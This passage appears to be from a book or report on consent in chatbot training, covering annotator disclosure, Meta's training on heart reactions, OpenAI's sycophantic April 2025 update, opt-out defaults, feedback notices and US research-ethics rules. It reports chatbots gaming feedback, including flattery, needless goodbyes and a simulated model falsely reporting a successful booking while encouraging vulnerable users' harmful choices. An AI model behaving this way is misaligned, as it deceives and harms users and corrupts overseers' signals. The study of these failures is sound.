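A randomised experiment could show how much knowing the purpose changes people's judgments in ordinary annotation. Two groups would compare the same pairs of chatbot replies, using the same standard and the same description of the system. One group would know only that it was in a study of how people judge text. The other would also read that its choices would train a chatbot for the public. A third group might read that the chatbot was a tutor for schoolchildren, which would show whether people respond to the training itself or to who will use the chatbot.

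Some pairs should concern everyday matters such as recipes, and others should raise moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair. If knowing the purpose makes people think harder about values, it should change their answers to the moral pairs more. Each group should also judge a few pairs twice, to measure how often people change their answers anyway. A question at the end could check whether participants understood the notice, but the main comparison should include those who get it wrong. Excluding them would mean comparing attentive people in one group with everyone in the other.

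Suppose 60 per cent of people choose to tell the friend when they don't know the purpose, and knowing it reduces this to 50 per cent. That would shrink the gap between the two answers' scores from 0.41 to zero. An experiment with about 390 people in each of two groups would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change on that one question. If the task took half an hour and paid £9 an hour, as *Label from Somewhere* did, wages for the two groups would total about £3,500.

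The experiment itself has a consent problem, because one group has to know less than the other. Participants could all agree at the start to hear some of the details later. The researchers would then train a chatbot on the informed group's choices, as promised, and add the other group's choices only if its members agreed after a full explanation.

### How much to say, and when

Telling annotators everything beforehand gives them the most control, and it makes sense when they are meant to have authority. In other cases, full disclosure could include which reply the researchers expect to win. Knowing that could bias the comparison, and few people would need the information to decide whether to take part.

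Explaining a task afterwards keeps the explanation from influencing the first set of labels. This works well for details like the researchers' hypothesis, but it is a poor way to disclose a purpose that some people would reject. Someone who objects to military work would find out only after doing it, and would then depend on the developer to delete her labels before training and to pay her anyway. Explaining afterwards also works only once per annotator, because someone who hears the explanation on Monday will still know it when she starts a similar task on Tuesday.

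For most paid work, giving a general explanation beforehand and withholding some details seems the best compromise. In research, for example, the short consent screen in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) says the study is about "preferences regarding AI system behavior", lists the personal data the researchers collect, and describes the task, but doesn't mention what they hope to find. It does tell participants that they will answer each of the ten scenarios twice. Even a practical detail like this can affect the results, because some people may try to remember their first answers and appear more consistent than they are.

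A developer that puts the judgments into a product would also need to describe the product and its uses. It could then withhold a detail that would be unlikely to make people refuse. For example, it could usually withhold the researchers' hypothesis, but it could not withhold the fact that a customer is military. It should also state in the notice that it has left something out, so that anyone uncomfortable with that can decline.

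A brief notice would probably be enough, since the longer one in *Opting In?* had no more effect. But annotators would have to read it, which the developer could check by asking them a simple question about the purpose of the work before they start. If the notice changes their labels, the developer can measure the change as long as it records what each annotator knew.

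## What happens when users' reactions train a live chatbot?

Unlike a paid annotator, who knows that someone wants her judgment, a user who taps a heart under a chatbot's reply may only mean "thanks". If the developer records the tap and trains the chatbot to earn more hearts, the tap becomes a training label that affects replies to other users.

### From a heart to a training label

Meta has trained Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot, on users' reactions. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart emoji, but do so for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned these hearts into a reward.

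The researchers first built a dataset of a million examples from real conversations. Each example contained a reply, the user's message, up to ten earlier turns, and a label of 1 if the reply had received a heart or 0 if it hadn't. An ordinary sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10 per cent, or 100,000 hearts. At the normal rate, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many.

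They then trained a small language model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Each user had seen only one reply, unlike an annotator who compares two. However, in a side experiment with Anthropic's 2022 dataset, reward models trained on single replies were only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two replies than models trained on pairs.

Users who never tap the heart also contribute to the training data, because the system records a 0 when they don't. That 0 may come from someone who found the answer useless, someone who was delighted and closed the app, or someone who didn't know the heart existed. Suppose a cheerful reply gets a heart from three users in 1,000 and a plain, accurate one gets a heart from one in 1,000. The cheerful reply scores higher, although 997 of the 1,000 people who read it didn't react.

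In the last step, the researchers trained a chatbot using three reward models at once. One was the heart model. The other two scored helpfulness and safety and were trained on annotators' judgments, so this method still relied on paid work. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.

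Meta could have used other reactions, but Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were plentiful enough, clearly positive, and correlated with users coming back. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. If half of new users normally stayed, 8 per cent higher odds would mean about 52 per cent staying. But ten percentage points is a hundred times the average share of replies that got a heart, and people who already like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return. The correlation doesn't show that training a chatbot to get hearts will keep users, let alone benefit them.

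### What the extra hearts cost

Meta then tested the three versions on the public, assigning users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate version and 28 per cent with the aggressive one, from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,097 and 1,280. The aggressive version earned about 280 more hearts per million messages, but training had changed the chatbot that wrote every message.

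The smaller increase is uncertain. The researchers calculate that the true gain could be anywhere from about 7 to 187 hearts per million. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user may send dozens of prompts and give several hearts, so the real range is probably wider.

The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 in the baseline to 1.46 in the moderate version and 1.28 in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues describe these as falls of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages mean little on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the better of two answers 0.25 apart about 56 per cent of the time, so the aggressive version's loss was real but moderate. On prompts designed to test safety, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.4 per cent to nearly 13 per cent in both heart-trained versions.

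The chatbot also became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and said goodbye more often. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline to 2.8 per cent in the aggressive version. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. So the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not anyone was leaving. It told one user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Others who typed gibberish got "Bye!" repeatedly.

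Another group at Meta was more sceptical of this use of reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group tried to predict several kinds of reaction, including thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, and concluded that such predictions are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

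They found that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs would therefore learn to answer at length instead of asking. If someone wants to know whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, the most useful reply may be "Does she already suspect?", but hardly anyone gives that a thumbs-up. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Meta AI's goodbyes raise much the same problem.

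Nie and colleagues ended up using two of these predictions to help choose example answers for training, and took their main reward from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Users' behaviour no longer labelled individual replies, but the company still measured each new version by how much more people used it.

### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including to the chatbot's memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting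 flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer comes out ahead, by 0.9 to 0.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer comes out ahead, by 0.8 to 0.6, even though neither signal has changed and the primary one still has more weight.

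OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results with users. According to four employees cited in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going.

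Once everyone had the update, complaints came quickly. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw it, and the rollback began the next day. The trial and the complaints may be consistent, since users can enjoy a single flattering reply but tire of them after fifty, and the people who complain online may not be typical of those in the trial.

It is unclear how much of this the thumbs reward caused. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's staff found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, named several possible causes, and reported no test that removed only the thumbs reward. The thumbs reward can't explain everything, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version the company had just restored.

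In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, it reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It said it still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

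Returning is weak evidence of that. The flattering version had done well on daily return, so a company that used this measure instead of thumbs ratings would probably have released it too. Companies also face commercial pressure to keep the measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

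Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The simulated users' descriptions contained clues that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and real people may be harder to tell apart. But a live chatbot that did learn this behaviour would still get excellent average ratings.

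### What has the user expressed?

Imagine that the user who asked about the affair gets the reply "Your friend is lucky to have you. Trust your instincts!" and gives it a heart. She may be relieved or just saying goodnight. She hasn't compared the reply with one that sets out the risks, or said that a chatbot should give the same advice to everyone whose friend is having an affair or has an unfaithful husband. She also pressed the heart before talking to her friend, so the label stays a 1 even if the talk goes badly.

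Her gratitude was real, so this isn't a non-attitude, but it would be a mistake to treat gratitude as a verdict on how a chatbot ought to behave. In Coyne's terms, a heart is at most evidence that something pleased a user, and it has no authority because nobody asked her to decide anything. Han and colleagues partly accept this limit. They call hearts "practical proxies" and don't claim to measure satisfaction directly, but they also present the method as a way to align chatbots with users' real preferences, which is a much larger claim.

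A reaction also depends on what the user can see. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users who couldn't see the error thought they had a ticket and rated the reply highly. Meta's heart model had a similar weakness, as it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

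Some kinds of user feedback are closer to a considered judgment. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't show what. ChatGPT also sometimes shows two answers and asks which the user prefers, nearly the same task annotators do. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce one of these requests and write that they "presume" the choice will train a future reward model. Ordinary users are unlikely to be sure of this when even researchers writing about RLHF had to presume it.

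### The case for listening to users

Users still have a strong claim to influence the chatbots they use. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whereas real users have their own goals and circumstances. When Katya rated conversations with people practising their English, she could judge the chatbot's tone, but only the learners knew whether its corrections had helped. InstructGPT's first group of annotators had about 40 people, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, in far more places and situations than any vendor could recruit from.

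However, users' reactions don't represent them equally. Someone who sends 200 messages a day has far more chances to press a heart than someone who sends two a week. Meta's hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. Some people affected by a chatbot don't use it. The friend and her husband can't rate the advice about the affair, though they have a great deal at stake in it.

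Taking part in a conversation can also distort a person's judgment of it. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, but adds that researchers have studied this too little. An annotator reading someone else's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery and may notice it more easily.

A developer could combine these strengths by using reactions to find problems and then having people judge those problems. If many users gave the chatbot's relationship advice a thumbs-down, for example, the developer could ask some of them what was wrong and, with their permission, show the conversations to people who have no stake in them. This would cost more than training directly on the ratings, and low cost is a large part of the appeal of user feedback. But users would still influence the chatbot, and they could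 explain what they meant.

### What people in a live test are told

Users contribute even when they press no buttons, because companies compare versions of a chatbot by watching how people behave with each. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) compares this to medicine and describes chatbot engineers as constantly running a kind of randomised trial. It says these engineers have more freedom to experiment than engineers of medical tools because the stakes are often lower, as long as the chat doesn't involve major life advice.

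That condition often fails. After the April episode, OpenAI said it had learned how many people use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user may be lonely or upset.

These tests can involve many people. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new version 10 per cent of traffic for a week and compared it with another 10 per cent on the old one. In November 2025 xAI spent two weeks releasing early builds of its chatbot Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users, in what it called a "silent rollout". It ran blind comparisons on live traffic, and the new model won about 65 per cent of them.

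Neither Han and colleagues nor OpenAI mentions telling people that they were in a test. Meta's researchers say that an internal board reviewed their study and judged the risk minimal, and that they analysed conversations without identifying details under the platform's terms of service. Removing names protects users' privacy, but they may still not know that the chatbot they confide in has been trained to get heart reactions. OpenAI admitted that it didn't announce the April update even when everyone received it, because it expected the change to be subtle.

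A company could tell people that they may be using a trial version without saying which version they have or how it differs. The comparison would stay blind, and anyone seeking serious advice could switch to the standard version. Some people would leave the trial, and the company would have to account for that in its results. OpenAI promised something similar, an extra "alpha" phase that users could choose to join before some releases. Such volunteers are probably keener on new features than most people, so the company would still have a reason to test on everyone else.

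## Do chatbot users know and agree that they are training models?

Most people who use a chatbot have given its maker permission to train on their conversations, usually by leaving a setting alone. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from six American developers, including privacy policies, linked pages and FAQs. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The documents date from May 2025, but the researchers also took account of a change Anthropic announced that August. Until then, Anthropic had promised to train on people's chats only if they opted in.

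| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Offers an opt-out | Names user feedback as training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Inferred from a notice in the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes, since the 2025 change | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

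"Not specified" means that King and colleagues found that the documents didn't address a practice or were ambiguous about it, so the company may still engage in it. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which warned that Amazon might keep people's interactions to improve its services, including AI models. Their account of Google is inconsistent, because they list an opt-out in a table but write in the text that the company offers no clear way to opt out.

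Finding all this out takes patience. King and colleagues read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone, and in nearly every case they found practices in secondary pages that the main privacy policy left out. Business customers get more protection by default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. Individual users have to find the protective setting themselves, even when they are asking about something as private as a lump in the breast.

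The default has not changed since. In February 2026, Christakis checked the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that all five trained on consumers' chats by default (*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, 2026). OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra, from later that year, describes the same default, with an option to refuse. OpenAI added that option in April 2023, after Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025).

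Opting out can have side effects. One of the five services makes people choose between keeping their chat history and keeping their chats out of training. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out and for five years otherwise, so someone who only means to help improve the chatbot also agrees to much longer storage.

### A rating can undo an opt-out

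Christakis found that on at least two of the five services, one press of a thumbs button silently overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* shows how such an exception works. It first lists the conditions under which the company uses consumers' chats to improve its models: the user has allowed it, the company has flagged the conversation for a safety review, or the user has explicitly opted in some other way, such as by joining a testing programme. Ratings come under a separate heading. Anthropic says that when someone presses thumbs up or down, "we will store the entire related conversation" for up to five years, and that it may use the feedback to train its models.

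Anthropic unlinks feedback from the person's user ID, such as an email address, before using it, and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. It also leaves out files in connected services such as Google Drive, unless the person has copied the contents into the chat. But the consumer page doesn't state outright that a rating overrides the training setting, so readers have to infer this from two parts of the page.

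The exception is plainer on Anthropic's page for business customers, also titled *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic doesn't train on these customers' chats by default, but if someone rates a reply, Anthropic may use their chats and coding sessions for training. The owner of a company's account can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons for everyone. Otherwise, an employee who gives a thumbs-up to a summary of a client's contract may also let Anthropic train on the contract, although she had no authority to allow that.

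OpenAI says it uses feedback from users whose data settings allow it, but this doesn't make clear what happens when someone who has opted out rates a reply.

Suppose a user has switched off training. She tells a chatbot about her friend's husband's affair and asks how to raise the subject. Then she asks for a recipe for the dinner where she plans to do it, and gives the answer a thumbs up. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the company can keep the recipe and everything that came before it. Removing her email address would still leave her friend's name and the husband's workplace in the chat, and neither of them has agreed to any of this. King and colleagues cite reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they regularly saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

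A company needs some of the conversation to interpret a rating, since a thumbs-down on "Yes, I would" is useless without the question. But it rarely needs the whole conversation. To judge a recipe, for example, it needs little more than the user's request for the recipe.

### What users know

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. They recruited on Prolific without mentioning privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it. Seventy-six per cent had already heard that companies may train models on users' chats, but only 29 per cent knew that they could opt out, and 7 per cent (15 people) had done so.

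This is a problem for any company that treats an untouched setting as agreement, because about 71 per cent of these people didn't know there was anything to refuse. The others more plausibly chose to leave the setting unchanged, although some may have meant to change it and never got round to it.

Many also misunderstood what opting out does. When Malki and colleagues showed them a mock settings page, 54 per cent correctly said the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought the model would also lose what it had learned from their data, and 10 per cent expected the company to keep training on their data anyway. People who believe they can undo their contribution later have less reason to be careful about what they share.

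Seventy-four per cent were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about the training itself, and it worried participants less than any other practice in the survey. But the question described an unnamed user's chats in general, and people may feel differently about particular subjects. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which fewer than 29 per cent accepted the use of health information for training. Many who accept training may also not realise that it can involve people reading their chats. Only 40 per cent of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard that a developer's staff might do so.

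The sample was small and well educated, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole population. But Grosse and Ebert (2025) ran a representative survey of 3,270 UK adults and also found that many didn't know how companies use their data.

Some users may not think of the company behind the chatbot at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States, had each try to book a hotel through both ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked them to draw where their data went. For ChatGPT, all 21 described data passing from themselves to the chatbot and on to the booking service, and left out OpenAI. For Gemini, nine left out Google. Of the other twelve, four treated Gemini and Google as one, four saw Gemini as a channel to Google, and four thought Gemini did most of the work and passed information to Google.

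A person who overlooks OpenAI may think of a thumbs-up as a message to the chatbot. But a hotel booking draws attention to the booking service, and the same people might have remembered OpenAI if the interviewers had asked who would see a rating. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Malki and colleagues asked about ratings.

### Why people press the button

In May 2023, for *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) asked 526 ChatGPT users whether they had given feedback through the site, and 84 per cent had. Seventy-six per cent had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63 per cent had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the first, and 29 per cent had written comments. About half of those who used the buttons said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT.

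The scarcity of hearts at Meta suggests that people in general rate replies much less often. Cooper and Zafiroglu advertised the survey on forums for AI enthusiasts, and on Prolific they screened people by asking whether they had given feedback. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and a fifth worked or had worked in AI or data science. The researchers say the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users.

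The survey is more useful for understanding why people give feedback. The 152 people who had written comments chose their main motive from a list. The most common was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own particular use, reporting a fault and suggesting a feature. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common. So some people who give feedback want to influence the system, but mostly to make it work better, and they don't seem to think they are telling it what is right.

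Cooper and Zafiroglu didn't put this question to people who had only pressed a button. People who make the effort to write a comment probably have a clearer purpose than those who only press a button. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the site, 35 per cent hadn't known that they could.

People also judge answers without pressing a feedback button. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, about 4 per cent of which contained feedback in the user's own messages, such as "wrong" or "the flow is not natural". These users were trying to get a better answer, but the study's researchers turned their complaints into training data about which answers people prefer. A company that is allowed to train on chats can do the same without the user pressing a button or seeing a notice.

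### What the feedback forms tell people

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, looked at 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini, six features of the shopping site eBay, and AI tools in apps such as WhatsApp. They also asked 24 eBay employees to grade the feedback forms of a dozen products, and tested their own form on 13 eBay users.

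Most of the 32 products gave users no information about whether their feedback would train the model for everyone or adjust their own recommendations, who would see it, or whether the company would receive the whole chat with it. Some forms included a disclaimer, but users usually saw it only after pressing thumbs up or thumbs down and opening a longer form. By then, the product had sometimes already sent the vote. Links marked "Learn more" mostly led to general privacy pages that rarely explained what happens to feedback.

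The benefit was often just as unclear. Frik and colleagues object to the phrase "your feedback will help improve the model" because it describes a benefit to the company. The phrase also leaves out that a rating might change the answers other users get.

Some of the 13 testers thought the thumbs referred to the text on the screen, and others thought they meant the whole feature. Many expected the company to receive the AI's output and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned information they hadn't typed, such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy that the form would include a record of the session, particularly because it was unclear how far back the record went.

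Many products also didn't let people edit or withdraw a rating they had sent by mistake. In some, pressing the filled-in thumb icon again made it look empty, but nothing explained whether this cancelled the vote. Frik and colleagues' own form showed an "Unsend" link for six seconds, but many testers didn't notice it until someone pointed it out.

eBay funded this research, two of the authors work there, and the company edited the paper to protect confidential information. The employees who graded the forms may also have favoured their employer's habits. But the main findings about notices are unflattering to the industry, and anyone can check them by pressing the buttons, though companies may have changed some of the forms since the researchers took screenshots in March 2025.

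Frik and colleagues wanted forms that people would enjoy using and that would give companies better data. Their aim was not informed consent, and this affects their advice. They recommend placing a short disclaimer beside the submit button, which would help. But they also write that people rarely read such disclaimers and that "their presence alone instills confidence". Such a disclaimer may get the company more ratings by reassuring people who haven't read it, without informing them.

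### Is pressing the button a way of agreeing?

A company can argue that pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is itself an act of agreement, so it doesn't need to ask for further permission. Pressing the button is optional, and people who don't press it can use the chatbot exactly as before. Those who do are evidently trying to tell the company something, and many of Frik and colleagues' testers expected part of the conversation to be sent with their rating.

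Pressing thumbs up differs from mailing a letter because the user may not know everything she is sending. If she presses it on a recipe, she shows that she is willing to send her opinion of the recipe. This doesn't show that she is willing to send what she wrote an hour earlier about her friend's marriage, since nothing about the button indicates that it covers this. People learned what a thumbs-up means from messaging apps and social media, where it expresses approval or thanks and doesn't change privacy settings.

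Whether users know that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down affects training matters most for people who have opted out. A company might say that a later, more specific instruction replaces an earlier, general one. If I tell my assistant never to share my letters and then hand her one to copy for a colleague, she should copy it, but I know that I am making an exception. A user who doesn't know that the rating affects training isn't making an exception to their refusal, and the company still has that clear refusal on record.

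The company also can't rely on most people not minding. Even if three-quarters of users have little or no concern about training, that doesn't amount to permission, just as most people's willingness to lend a ladder doesn't entitle a neighbour to take one without asking. And the exception for ratings affects only people who had opted out, who are the least likely to be indifferent.

The alternative is to count pressing a button as agreement only if the company shows the consequence next to it. Some evidence suggests that people care about being told. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their conversations with an organisation. The researchers randomly varied who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, why it wanted them, which conversations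 it received and what protections applied. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

Scenarios in which people weren't told about the collection scored 4.2 points lower for appropriateness and 2.4 points higher for concern than scenarios in which they were asked for consent beforehand. Removing personal details changed each score by about 2 points. The purpose of the collection had no detectable effect, so training future AI models was about as acceptable as fighting terrorism or personalising adverts.

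These effects are small. Even when someone asked for consent, made the conversations anonymous and removed personal details, the predicted rating for the baseline scenario was about 41, on the inappropriate side of 50. So a company can't make people comfortable with sharing just by asking first. The scenarios also said only that someone had asked for consent, not whether the person had agreed, so some participants may have imagined saying no and reasonably disliked the scenario.

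Tran and colleagues found almost no difference between asking people and only telling them. But participants were reading about sharing that had already happened and had no decision to make, so the finding may not justify a company posting a notice and doing nothing more. For a user who is about to share, a notice is useful mainly because she can still decide not to.

A company might also object, with some evidence, that notices don't work. Frik and colleagues' testers found the disclaimer clear, but some said they probably wouldn't read it in real life. In the *Opting In?* experiments, most people who agreed to train an AI skipped the explanation. But people may pay more attention to information that appears while they are typing. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a privacy panel appeared beside the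 chat, and seven participants said the study had made them think more about what they share. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". The participants knew they were in a study, however, and its tasks included censoring private data, so ordinary users might well ignore the same panel.

The company can protect users who don't read the notice by collecting very little by default. When an opted-out user rates a response, the product could send only the rating unless she takes a second step to share the conversation. The company could still see, for instance, that thumbs-down ratings had risen from 2 to 3 per cent after an update, but it couldn't train a reward model on them without the text.

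The company would probably lose few labels by taking the extra step. If 7 per cent of users have opted out, as in Malki and colleagues' survey, and they rate replies as often as everyone else, the company would lose the text behind at most 7 per cent of its ratings. The lost conversations would come from unusually private people, so the remaining data would represent them less well, but they had already asked the company to leave them out.

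The case for a second step is weaker for people who haven't opted out. The company may already train on their chats, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down mainly adds a judgment to text it already has. A sentence beside the button would be enough if the original permission was sound. It probably wasn't for the many users who never knew they could opt out, and a better notice beside the button can't fix that. The company would have to ask users about training when they sign up.

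### A notice at the button

For a user who has opted out, a sufficient notice could read as follows, with the details changed to fit the company's actual practice:

> You have turned off training for your chats. If you share this conversation with your rating, our staff may read all of it. We may use it to train models that answer other people. We will keep it for up to five years. We will remove your account details, but not names or other facts you typed. Once we have trained a model on it, we can't fully take it back out.

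Two buttons would appear below it, "Send only my rating" and "Share this conversation too", along with a way to cancel. The company would send nothing until the user chose.

The notice begins with the earlier refusal because the user may have set it months ago and forgotten it. In the recipe case, the user is thinking about dinner, so "From your first message to your last" reminds her that the sensitive part further up the page is included. The notice says "Models that answer other people" because "improve the model" could mean almost anything. The sentence about names should prompt her to think of her friend, whom nobody else will ask. If the company could limit what it takes to the last few messages, it should offer that too. Some people who would refuse to share everything might agree to share less.

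A user who hasn't opted out could see something much shorter:

> We may use your rating, with this conversation, to train our models to give other people more answers like this one, or fewer.

This notice should appear before a user first presses a rating button, with a link to the training setting. Showing it every time would be tiresome, and people would soon stop noticing it. The company could show the full text for the first few ratings and then keep it behind a small label, but it should show the full text again whenever the use of the ratings changes.

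A developer could test these notices by asking a few hundred users, a day after they rated a reply, what they had sent. If many users who shared a conversation thought they had sent only a thumbs-up, the notice would have failed, even if it was accurate.

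## When does research ethics require an annotator's consent?

A company that wants people to compare chatbot replies can simply hire them. A university team that pays for the same comparisons may first need permission from an ethics board, which may insist on informed consent. In the United States, these requirements depend mostly on the Common Rule, a federal regulation that grew out of scandals in medicine and social science and wasn't written with annotators in mind. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes the Tuskegee study, in which researchers promised free healthcare to 399 Black men with syphilis and then left them untreated to watch the disease progress.

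### Whom the rule covers

The current US Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, even if the research takes place abroad (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Institutions can also agree to follow it for other research, and Shmueli and colleagues report that virtually all American universities do. A company that uses only private money and has made no such agreement generally doesn't have to follow it.

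Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A study of how people judge lies would count. A company that collects labels only to improve its own chatbot probably isn't doing research in this sense, but it may be if its engineers also want to publish what they learn.

A human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A person is also a human subject if the researcher handles identifiable private information about them. Interaction includes ordinary communication, so posting a task on a crowdsourcing site and collecting the answers counts. Disputes about annotators are therefore mostly over whether the information collected is "about" them.

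If annotators are human subjects and the study isn't exempt, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve it before it starts. The board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns aren't scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It checks that the risks are reasonable, that the researchers will select subjects fairly, and that they will seek informed consent unless the rules allow a waiver.

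Even a full review might not cover what an annotator cares about most. Under the rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board should therefore consider whether reading hate speech will distress an annotator, but not whether the resulting chatbot will mislead the public or help an army. The board can still require researchers to tell her about such uses if it thinks this would meaningfully protect her rights or welfare.

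### What exempt status means

Many annotation studies would qualify for an exemption. The University of Arizona's *Exempt Research* (2020) explains that an exempt study is still research on people, but its risk is so low that the other federal requirements don't apply.

One exemption covers surveys and interviews. A study can qualify if the researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, or if disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably harm a participant's job, finances or reputation, or expose them to legal trouble. The exemption doesn't require consent, so a researcher who asks 500 people which of two chatbot replies they prefer may be studying human subjects without any federal duty to get their consent.

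Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions, such as having adults play an online game. Participants must agree beforehand, and the researcher must have no reason to expect them to find the activity offensive or embarrassing. This second condition would rule out many hate-speech tasks. If the researcher plans to deceive participants about the study's purpose, they must first be told that they will be unaware of it or misled about it, and agree to that.

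Universities can be stricter. Ohio State's *Exempt Research* requires consent even for exempt studies if researchers interact with the participants.

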